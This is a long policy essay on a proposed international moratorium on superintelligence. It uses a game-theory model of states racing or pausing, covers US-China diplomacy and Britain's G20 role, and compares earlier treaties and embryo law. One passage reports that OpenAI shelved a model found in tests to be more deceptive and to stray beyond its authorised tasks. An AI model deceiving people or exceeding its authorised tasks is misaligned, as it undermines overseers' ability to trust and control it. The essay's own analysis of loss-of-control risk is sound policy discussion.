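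Hassabis has since backed more practical ideas. In July he called for an American-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). FINRA is American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. In September, amid public alarm about AI, he endorsed a proposal from Dario Amodei, writing that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) indicates that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already sided with Amodei. Endorsing a rival's proposal requires little of a chief executive, though, and Hassabis's own offer to pause still depends on everyone else.

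From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the month of Lord Hunt's article, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The change is consistent with Amodei's argument in January that others would build whatever one company gave up. It also supports Lord Hunt's case, because Anthropic talks about the danger more than most companies do and still kept its promise for less than three years.

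The main counter-example is OpenAI, which in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it does what people intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI held back a product it could have sold, which is more restraint than Lord Hunt's article suggests. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it had delayed a product without giving up on building more capable ones. It also had commercial reasons to be careful, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell.

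Rival companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to stop, so governments would have to be involved even if every chief executive sincerely wanted a moratorium.

### Why a state might race anyway

Lord Hunt told the Lords that no nation, "not even President Trump's US", had an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or weapons. Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, makes the same argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. He writes that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology beyond control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

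But a state that races accepts some chance of losing control in return for some chance of winning. A simple game with invented numbers shows when that looks worthwhile. In it, two states each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence.

- If both pause, each gets 0.
- If one races alone and keeps control, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. The chance that it loses control is p, and that costs both states 90.
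- If both race, they take less care, so the chance of losing control rises slightly, to q. If they keep control, each is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10, which averages 0.

At p = 5%, a state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. The same calculation gives the other results in the table.

| What happens | Value to the first state | p = 5%, q = 7% | p = 20%, q = 25% |
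|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other pauses | 10(1 − p) − 90p | 5 | −10 |
| It pauses and the other races | −10(1 − p) − 90p | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −90q | −6.3 | −22.5 |

At the lower risk, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings 5 instead of 0 if the other pauses, and −6.3 instead of −14 if the other races. Both therefore race and end up with −6.3, although each would get 0 if both paused.

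At the higher risk, each state will pause if it expects its rival to pause, and otherwise race. Pausing yields 0 rather than −10 if the rival pauses, while racing yields −22.5 rather than −26 if the rival races.

Lord Hunt's argument works only at the higher risk. With these payoffs, a government no longer gains by racing alone once p reaches 10%, which is also the figure Lord Markham told the Lords that serious people give. The threshold depends on how bad losing control would be. If the loss is 990 instead of 90, because it means extinction, the threshold falls to 1%. Two governments could therefore accept the same probability and still disagree about whether to race, because one thinks mostly about extinction and the other about being beaten.

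Governments may well disagree about the probability of the risk. If one believes the lower estimates and another believes the higher ones, the first will race whatever happens, and the second, expecting this, will race as well. An agreement therefore requires them to hold roughly the same view of the risk, and above all requires the more sceptical government to change its mind.

Browne's comparison with the first nuclear test in 1945 shows why persuasion is difficult. Some of the physicists had feared that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that nobody has done a similar calculation for superintelligence and found the danger negligible. Nobody has calculated that the danger is large either, so a government that wants to race can choose a low estimate of the risk.

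Each government also needs some assurance that the other will pause. At the higher risk, it should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that its rival will. At that probability, the chance of saving 3.5 by racing against a rival that races balances the chance of losing 10 by racing against one that has paused. If p is only 12% and q is 15%, it would need to be about 75% sure. The less dangerous governments think superintelligence is, the more reliable the checks on an agreement have to be.

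Good checks could make an agreement hold even at the lower risk. A state that cheats alone expects to gain 5, but if its rival finds out in time and starts racing too, it expects to lose 6.3. Once the chance of such discovery exceeds about 44%, a state expects to lose by cheating. Both governments would still have to want an agreement.

### The objection to pausing alone

At both levels of risk, the worst position is to pause while the other side races. Lord Markham made this point in January. He said North Korea had acquired nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and large, visible plants. He thought superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He also thought whoever built it first would probably take everything, so he opposed "a one-sided moratorium" that would bind Britain while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on.

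He was the last to speak before the minister, who did not address his point. Lord Hunt could have replied that he was asking for an international moratorium. The objection applies better to Browne, who wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition, and to ControlAI's draft bill, which would take effect whether or not other countries followed.

Britain is not one of the two main countries in the race to build superintelligence. If it stopped and American companies continued, North Korea would be no closer to getting there first. A British ban would therefore be less dangerous than Lord Markham fears, but it would also do little to slow the race.

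He also underestimates how much equipment a developer needs today. Leading companies train their models in huge data centres full of scarce chips. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. China has far more money and engineers than al-Qaeda. But Lord Markham's argument would get stronger during a long moratorium, because more efficient training methods would steadily reduce the equipment needed.

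The idea that the winner takes all assumes that the winner stays in control of the superintelligence it builds. If the risk of losing control is 20%, even a state with no competitors should expect building it to do more harm than good to its own interests.

Lord Markham proposed spending heavily on safety research instead, including on a kill switch that Britain could offer to the world. That would be worth having. But in the game, if the research cut the risk of losing control from the higher figures to the lower ones, two states that might have paused together would both race. They would be safer than if they had raced at the higher risk, but worse off than if they had paused.

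Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, doubted that there would be any negotiation to join. She thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term. She said that America would not regulate the development of AI while Donald Trump was in the White House, and would probably obstruct others who tried. In the meantime, she wanted Britain to require researchers to tell the government what they were doing, and companies to report on their AI and submit to audits.

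Lord Hunt had already conceded that the times were "not exactly fertile" for international agreements, but said Britain should start talking anyway. Baroness Foster suggested starting with the Commonwealth, whose parliamentary association had called for a common framework of AI regulation. Neither explained how to overcome an American president's refusal.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The New Delhi summit in February made no progress toward a moratorium. Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a closing declaration that was built on voluntary initiatives and put no limit on what companies may develop.

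Washington then tried to prevent new rules elsewhere. Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) that, before the G20 summit the US was due to host in Miami in December, a White House official said it would press the other members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. G20 ministers backed the US position in a declaration that TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes as unanimous, although European delegates had misgivings. TechRepublic attributes China's signature to tactics, since China and the US both benefit if no one else regulates their companies. If the declaration was unanimous, Britain also supported it, shortly before it was due to take over the G20 presidency.

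Baroness Neville-Jones was right to this extent, but she was too pessimistic about dialogue. In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

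The White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which could mislead a British campaigner. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The governments have agreed to talk about AI in general, and neither announcement mentions a limit on building systems that surpass humans.

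*Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump, asked about regulating advanced AI, said he would "leave it exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Beijing also described its dialogue with the US as an "important pathway", according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Xi's language is closer to Lord Hunt's, but a government can call for human control while its companies develop AI as fast as they can.

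Bessent said the talks had begun by 11 November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. The second version would let machines make many smaller decisions.

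Still, this is close to Lord Hunt's point about military AI, since two rivals have now accepted a common interest in keeping control of their weapons, though without slowing development. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

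A government that expects to win the race has less reason to sign a treaty. Suppose Washington thinks it would win nine races out of ten, and values a win at 10, a loss at −10, a treaty at 0 and losing control of the AI at −90. If both sides keep control, racing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or 8. With a 7% risk of losing control, racing is worth 0.93 × 8 − 0.07 × 90, or about 1.1, so Washington would refuse even a treaty that both sides were certain to keep. At a 25% risk, racing is worth −16.5 and Washington should sign. Its confidence of winning matters less than its estimate of the danger. Trump has called warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "HOAX", though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he acknowledges some lesser risks.

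The two countries have some common ground on AI risk. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds the same basic idea across national frameworks, that someone should test models for four severe dangers before release. Chinese frameworks and American state laws also require companies to report serious incidents quickly. Officials who receive such reports from both countries might come to similar views of the risk. Unless they do, neither country has a reason to stop in the game.

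American policy could also change from within. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants the world to follow its lead on AI but is internally divided. Bessent has played down his differences with the Commerce Secretary over chip exports. A British diplomat would face several American positions, though the President's would ultimately decide policy.

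### The Sanders and Casar bill

The American proposal closest to Lord Hunt's is a bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). That threshold is ten times the cap that Scher and his colleagues propose, so under the bill developers could keep training models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1.

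The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Because the pause could not end until the department was fully staffed, whoever controlled its budget and appointments would largely control how long the pause lasted.

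If the bill passed, Lord Markham's objection would apply more strongly to the United States than to Britain, because the United States is one of the two countries leading the race. A Congress that had stopped its own companies would have good reason to demand the same of China, and Lord Hunt's treaty would gain a powerful sponsor. This is unlikely while Trump is President. For now, the bill's supporters are sympathetic contacts for British ministers in Washington, but they cannot sign a treaty.

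### What Britain has to bargain with

Lord Hunt thinks Britain is well placed to lead, and Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister since July, agrees. Burnham told reporters before the UN General Assembly in September that Britain was "uniquely positioned" and could act as an "honest broker", citing its relations with the EU, America and China and the expertise of AISI.

The UK's most obvious asset is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Ministers have ready access to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a British law could reach one of the world's leading AI laboratories. But DeepMind's American parent company could move the work abroad if the law were too strict. When Hassabis proposed a referee for the industry, he wanted the United States to lead it.

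AISI is probably more useful. If governments will not stop until they share a view of the risk, AISI can help by measuring dangerous abilities and publishing what it finds, which a campaign or a summit cannot do. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who replied to Lord Hunt in January, said that AISI had been coordinating an international network on testing advanced AI since December. She listed the United States, the EU, Singapore, Canada, Australia and Kenya among its members, but not China, which may not readily accept findings from a network of other countries. AISI also depends on companies voluntarily letting it test their models, as Lord Tarassenko pointed out in the same debate.

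Britain has brought countries together on AI before. Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the first AI safety summit "a major diplomatic achievement" because Britain persuaded the United States, the EU, China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign a joint commitment. That commitment did not require anyone to halt anything. Lord Clement-Jones reminded the Lords that Britain did not sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although sixty countries did. If Britain now asks others to accept binding limits, it may have to explain why it refused to sign that declaration.

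The G20 presidency is a better opportunity than any Lord Hunt mentioned. Britain takes over in December 2026 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Chinese report relaying The Economist, says Burnham has admitted that designing a regime both America and China accept will not be easy. His model is Gordon Brown, who used the presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says Burnham will begin by seeking consensus on technical standards for developing advanced AI. It lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within his own government and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

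The country chairing the G20 can set the agenda but cannot make other members agree. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the group's declarations are not binding, and members adopted the Johannesburg declaration without American support. Burnham could follow that precedent if he mainly wanted a declaration. But a moratorium without the United States would leave most of the leading laboratories free to continue.

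Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) likewise describes the presidency as a chance for Britain to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Lord Hunt's moratorium would go further than these guardrails or the Manchester Compact on human oversight that Burnham hopes to conclude. If Britain needs both countries' support for these measures, it certainly needs it for a moratorium.

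The summit may also come too late. It ends less than five weeks before 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project thinks AI could have overtaken top experts. If that forecast is roughly right, Britain would need at least an interim agreement well before the leaders meet in Manchester.

### A duty to negotiate, and a coalition of smaller states

ControlAI's draft would legally require the Home Secretary to seek an international agreement (clauses 32 and 33). No British statute can oblige another country to agree, and a court would be reluctant to tell ministers how to negotiate. The duty would matter mainly within the UK, because a later government that wanted to abandon the effort would have to break the law or ask Parliament to repeal it. The Home Secretary is an odd choice for the task, since the Prime Minister and the Foreign Secretary would have to do most of the persuading.

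Browne's coalition would start with whichever states were willing. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and recommends that Britain help. In January, Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, had named South Korea and Australia as possible partners because they had already begun to regulate AI. But he wanted to work with them on measured regulation, and thought moratoriums would fail.

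Lord Hunt's claim about national interests fits these countries best. A state with no realistic chance of building superintelligence first cannot win the game's 10 points, but would still lose 90 if somebody else lost control. It should want the race to stop even if it thinks the risk is small.

Such states are not the ones racing to build superintelligence, so they can pause without making anyone safer. To have an effect, they would have to withhold something the racers need. Some could refuse to host data centres. The Netherlands has more leverage than Britain, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A coalition that used such means against American companies would start a serious quarrel with Washington, and neither Browne nor Lord Hunt discusses whether Britain should be prepared for one.

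A disaster might persuade the great powers even if smaller states could not. Chatham House (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on governing AI might become possible only once the consequences of inaction were too serious to ignore, and that a crisis, such as the loss of control over an AI system, could create a "narrow opening". The talks between Trump and Xi fit this pattern on a small scale, as they followed weeks of public alarm. Britain could prepare for a crisis by lining up partners and drafting an agreement. But supporters of a moratorium cannot rely on a crisis to bring it about, because they fear the first real loss of control would be irreversible.

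## What earlier treaties and British embryo law show

Lord Hunt answers doubts that states would sign a moratorium by pointing out that they have signed difficult treaties before. His speech and article together cite five treaties and British law on embryo research. Lord Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in the Lords debate. Most of these agreements did a lot of good, but several took much longer than Lord Hunt's summary suggests, and none required the strongest powers to give up what they wanted most.

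### The missile treaty of 1987

The nuclear treaty that Lord Hunt leaves unnamed is almost certainly the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

*INF Treaty*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union reached the agreement. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying missiles that could hit all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to negotiate and, if that failed, to station 572 American missiles in Europe. Talks opened in 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles started to arrive, and in January 1985 the two governments agreed to negotiate again. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

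Inspectors from each country could visit the other's missile bases, watch the missiles being destroyed and keep a permanent watch outside one factory. Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice inspections over thirteen years. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under their first agreement to reduce their nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association (2003).

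The right to inspect expired in 2001, which left only satellites and other remote means. In 2014 Washington formally accused Moscow of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Moscow denied it and made accusations of its own, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Lord Hunt concedes that his treaties had imperfections, but he doesn't mention that this one has ended. It did keep a class of weapon out of Europe for most of three decades. But Scher and his colleagues think a halt to superintelligence might also have to last for decades, and cheating on it could do more damage than a few illegal missiles.

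His claim in the Lords that over 98% of the world's nations had ratified the INF Treaty was wrong, since it had only two parties. He may have been thinking of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined but which dates from 1968. Britain was not a party to the INF Treaty, but it hosted some of the American missiles and agreed to let Soviet inspectors in.

Supporters of a moratorium can fairly say that two enemies reached agreement within three years of deciding to resume talks that had collapsed. Critics can reply that NATO got its treaty by deploying missiles first, so a country that stops early has nothing to trade. That lesson is hard to apply to superintelligence, because a government that builds a missile for leverage can later dismantle it, but it could not trade away a superintelligent system that had escaped its control. A lead in computer chips might provide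 leverage instead.

### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Lord Hunt writes that states drafted it and brought it into force in the 1990s, but most of the work came earlier. Sweden got chemical and biological weapons onto the agenda of the Geneva disarmament conference in 1968, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, published by the Indian government's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (UNIDIR, 2023) records several drafts in the 1970s, then four years of talks between Washington and Moscow, then an American draft in 1984. Negotiators settled the text in September 1992, and it took effect in April 1997. In a retrospective for Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), a participant in the talks gave part of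 the credit to the end of the Cold War.

Agreeing the text therefore took 24 years, and the convention became binding only after nearly 29. At that pace, a moratorium on superintelligence would take effect in the 2050s.

The 98% figure is right for this convention, which has 193 parties by the usual count. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it.

Britain did much to shape the treaty, though "central role" is a little generous because the pace depended on the two superpowers. It submitted its own draft in 1976, and in February 1984 it told the Geneva conference that routine visits to declared factories would not be enough. The United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* (1984) called challenge inspection "essential", meaning that a state could demand a visit to a site where it suspected cheating. The final text includes this right, along with routine checks on the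 civilian chemical industry. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, however, and American law allows the President to refuse one on grounds of national security.

By July 2023, states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Syrian government used chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013, and Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Even so, the world has far fewer chemical weapons than it had in 1990, and Lord Hunt can reasonably say that the convention made it safer.

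Baroness Foster told the Lords that Geoffrey Hinton had also pointed to chemical weapons, but she described the model as "the Geneva convention on the use of chemical weapons" (Hansard). That sounds like the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned only the use of chemical weapons. States kept making and storing gas under it, and Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. A ban on use would be a poor template for superintelligence, because people fear losing control of a system soon after somebody builds it, whatever its intended use.

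Lord Hunt does not mention the Biological Weapons Convention, though Britain arguably did more for it than for any treaty on his list. Britain tabled the first draft in 1969, and within about three years the conference agreed a weaker version with no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of two decades, partly under cover of civilian drug research. Biology resembles AI in that the same laboratories, skills and equipment serve both lawful and forbidden work. The convention is a warning that states may agree to a ban quickly because nobody can check whether they comply.

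The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between unequal parties. Five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept international inspection, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Britain was one of the five and one of the treaty's three official custodians. But the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts, so Britain was important mainly because it already had nuclear weapons.

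Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Lord Markham took North Korea as evidence that determined states get the weapons anyway. A supporter of the moratorium would point to the dozens of countries that could have built a bomb and did not. Both are right about the record, but a few failures are much easier to tolerate when states can deter each other from using the weapon. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, a treaty with the same success rate would not be good enough. The treaty's unequal bargain would also be a poor model for Lord Hunt, because the equivalent today would let the United States and China continue while everybody else stopped.

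### Landmines and the arms trade

The Ottawa Treaty, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, is the best example of a treaty agreed quickly. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference of 50 states by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that he avoided the United Nations disarmament talks, where any state could block a decision, and worked with campaigners and willing small and middle powers. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

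Members must destroy their mine stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They report on their own progress, and campaigners publish an independent account every year. By 2026, 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. For years even they mostly avoided using the mines, which supporters of a moratorium could cite as proof that a coalition can shame states that stay out. That restraint has since weakened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025. According to the mine-clearance charity MAG, Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Poland left in the same week that Lord Hunt's article presented the treaty as a credit to British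 diplomacy. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine also declared its membership "suspended", which the other members said the treaty does not allow. The Pentagon ordered a looser American policy on mines.

All five departing states gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines after joining the treaty in 2012, and in October 2026 its army was looking for suppliers of a million new ones. Nine days after that news, Finland's president helped convene leaders from 29 countries to discuss keeping advanced AI under human control. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, points out that Finland's reason for leaving the treaty also threatens its effort on AI. Finland left because a hostile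 neighbour had never joined, and any AI agreement that leaves out a major developer would give its members the same reason to leave. The comparison is fair, but perhaps understates the problem for AI. Finland went without mines for more than a decade and was not invaded, whereas a state that paused work on superintelligence could fall behind in months.

Britain helped with the Ottawa Treaty, but Canada convened the process and Austria drafted the working text. The G8 Research Centre in Toronto credits Britain with a leading role at Axworthy's conference in 1996, and Britain had announced support for a total ban that April. But The Independent reported in 1997 that the Conservative government had also been looking into replacing its old mines with "smart" ones, which destroy themselves after a time. Britain fully supported the ban only under the Labour government elected that May. It ratified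 the treaty in July 1998, as one of the forty states whose ratifications brought it into force (Hansard (1998)), and destroyed its last operational stocks in October 1999, three years early (Hansard (1999)).

The new government's first step was a British moratorium, which Lord Hunt oddly does not cite. On 21 May 1997 Robin Cook and George Robertson, the Foreign and Defence Secretaries, announced that British forces would stop using anti-personnel mines until 2005 or until an effective treaty took effect, whichever came first. Disarmament Diplomacy's *New UK Landmines Policy* (1997) reprints the announcement, in which Cook said the policy would let Britain "lead by force of example". Ministers could still permit the use of mines in an exceptional operation and would then report it to Parliament.

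Britain thus stopped alone until a stated date while negotiating for everyone to stop, and a treaty followed within seven months. Britain also gave up little by pausing. It had not exported such mines for about a decade, Cook said they had limited military use, and Canada had already set a date for signing. A British pause on superintelligence might share the first of these advantages, since Britain has no superintelligence to export, but it would not share the other two.

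The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, regulates arms exports without banning any weapon. Its members must refuse to export arms that they know would be used for genocide or similar crimes, and must assess the risks of other exports. They report annually and face no inspections. Britain has a stronger claim to a central role in this treaty than in the others, since it was one of seven countries that proposed the 2006 resolution that began the process. Seven years is quick for the UN, but Russia never signed the treaty and the United States never ratified it. The treaty is a better precedent for Lord Hunt's "targeted regulation" than for his moratorium.

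### The ozone layer

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and ratification was not universal until 2009. Lord Clement-Jones mistakenly told the Lords that in 1987 every country signed it within two years. He may have been thinking of the two and a half years between an earlier framework convention and the protocol. That is still very fast, and the protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty ever made.

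The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs and similar gases, which destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. People used these gases in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments acted before scientists had settled every question. They first agreed to halve CFC production, then agreed in 1990 to phase it out completely as the evidence improved. Members stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to alternatives.

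British scientists found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. British ministers at first resisted deep cuts that would have hurt the country's chemical industry, but they later became enthusiastic enough to host the 1990 conference.

Lord Clement-Jones concluded that rapid agreement is possible "when threats are universal", which is partly right. No country gained from a damaged ozone layer, much as no country gains from an AI that nobody controls. But CFCs offered nobody a decisive advantage over a rival, and chemical companies had promising substitutes. Cheating could also be detected from far away. When somebody in eastern China secretly resumed production of a CFC, scientists noticed the rise in the atmosphere, and emissions fell again after they published their findings.

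The protocol is a better model for designing a moratorium than for getting countries to sign one. Members could tighten its targets without a new treaty, and its trade rules made staying out expensive. A coalition on superintelligence could copy both features. Its trade rules could, for instance, ban sales of chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the coalition.

### Embryo research

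In his article, Lord Hunt says Britain has led in regulating powerful technologies "before they fully materialised", and gives "in vitro fertilization standards in the 1990s" as the example. The claim is wrong for IVF as a treatment. The first baby conceived in a laboratory, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham in July 1978. Parliament passed its law twelve years later, when doctors had already used IVF to help thousands of couples have children.

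It fits embryo research much better. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on fertilisation and embryology. The committee reported in 1984 and recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells from which the body begins to take shape. After that, an embryo can no longer split into twins, which gave some of the committee a reason to think that an individual begins there.

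Lord Hunt repeated Baroness Harding's statement that embryos could survive for only two days when Warnock set the fourteen-day limit. That figure is too low, because the British pioneers of IVF had grown embryos to the stage they reach at about five days by 1971. Still, the limit did not stop anyone's work for more than thirty years. Scientists did not get close to it until 2016, when two teams reached twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule.

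The six years between her report and the law were less orderly than Lord Hunt's account suggests. In 1985 Enoch Powell introduced a private member's bill that would have ended embryo research. MPs backed it at second reading by 238 votes to 66, but it ran out of time. The Medical Research Council and the doctors' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority with no legal powers, partly to show that scientists would act responsibly. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 replaced it with a statutory regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Under the Act, researchers need a licence, must show that their work requires embryos, and may use them only for listed purposes. Anyone who breaks the fourteen-day limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

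As a junior health minister, Lord Hunt asked the Lords in January 2001 to let scientists use embryos to study diseases such as Parkinson's and diabetes, as well as infertility and congenital disease. He told the House that the HFEA had received 130 research applications in ten years and rejected 17 (Hansard). Lord Alton of Liverpool wanted a select committee to report before the House approved the change. Lord Hunt opposed the delay, but offered a committee afterwards and promised that the government would review the rules in the light of its report. He won by 212 votes to 92, a result he recalled in a 2015 debate on a technique to prevent inherited disease (Hansard, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*). He again supported going ahead in that debate, and asked "what would be gained by delay?"

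In 2001 Lord Hunt argued for the opposite of a moratorium, letting research proceed under licence while a committee examined the ethics. That does not conflict with his position on AI, because a stem cell experiment that goes wrong harms few people and a regulator can revoke the licence. But British embryo law permits licensed research within a fixed limit, so it supports a similar regime for AI more directly than it supports a halt. Baroness Harding drew on the same history when she proposed her ethics commission, but the minister described AISI's scientific work instead of addressing her proposal (Hansard).

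The fourteen-day limit works partly because it is a number, which makes it easy to tell when an embryo has passed it. The closest equivalent in AI is the cap on training compute that Scher and his colleagues propose. But Warnock set her limit well beyond what anyone could do then, so it hardly restricted scientists, while the proposed cap is below what the leading companies already do. To follow Warnock's approach, a government would have had to limit AI around 2015. When embryo researchers later approached fourteen days, there was pressure to extend the limit, and in 2024 the HFEA supported raising it to 28.

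Human cloning offers a closer parallel from Lord Hunt's own career. In the same speech of January 2001, he promised a bill to put the ban on reproductive cloning beyond doubt. That November a court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation and cloning involves none. Parliament passed an emergency law within weeks. Britain had banned something that nobody had yet done, and it continued to license research that used the same laboratory technique. The 1990 Act's definition was written with care but still missed the next method, and any statute that tries to define superintelligence runs the same risk.

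The attempt to agree an international treaty is less encouraging. Almost every government opposed the birth of cloned babies, and from 2001 France and Germany sought a UN treaty against it. Other countries insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research. Britain refused to accept that, and in 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which Britain voted against. States that agreed on the main danger failed to make a treaty because they disagreed about related research. Negotiators on superintelligence would face a similar dispute over automated AI research.

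### How superintelligence compares

The table sets the cases against superintelligence. It leaves out the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales and does not ban a product.

| What states restricted | Did it already exist? | Could outsiders see it? | How much did states want it? | Was there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | Yes | Yes, at bases and factories | Moderately | Yes, other nuclear missiles |
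| Chemical weapons | Yes | Partly, as ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals | Little, if they had better weapons | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly, as the plants are large | Very much | An ally's protection, for some |
| Landmines | Yes | Hardly, until someone laid them | Little, except near a hostile border | Partly |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes, in the atmosphere | For commercial reasons only | Yes, within a few years |
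| Embryos beyond fourteen days | No | Only through inspection | Hardly at all | Yes, younger embryos |
| Superintelligence | No | The data centres, but not easily their purpose | Very much, in the leading countries | For many civilian uses, but not for winning a race |

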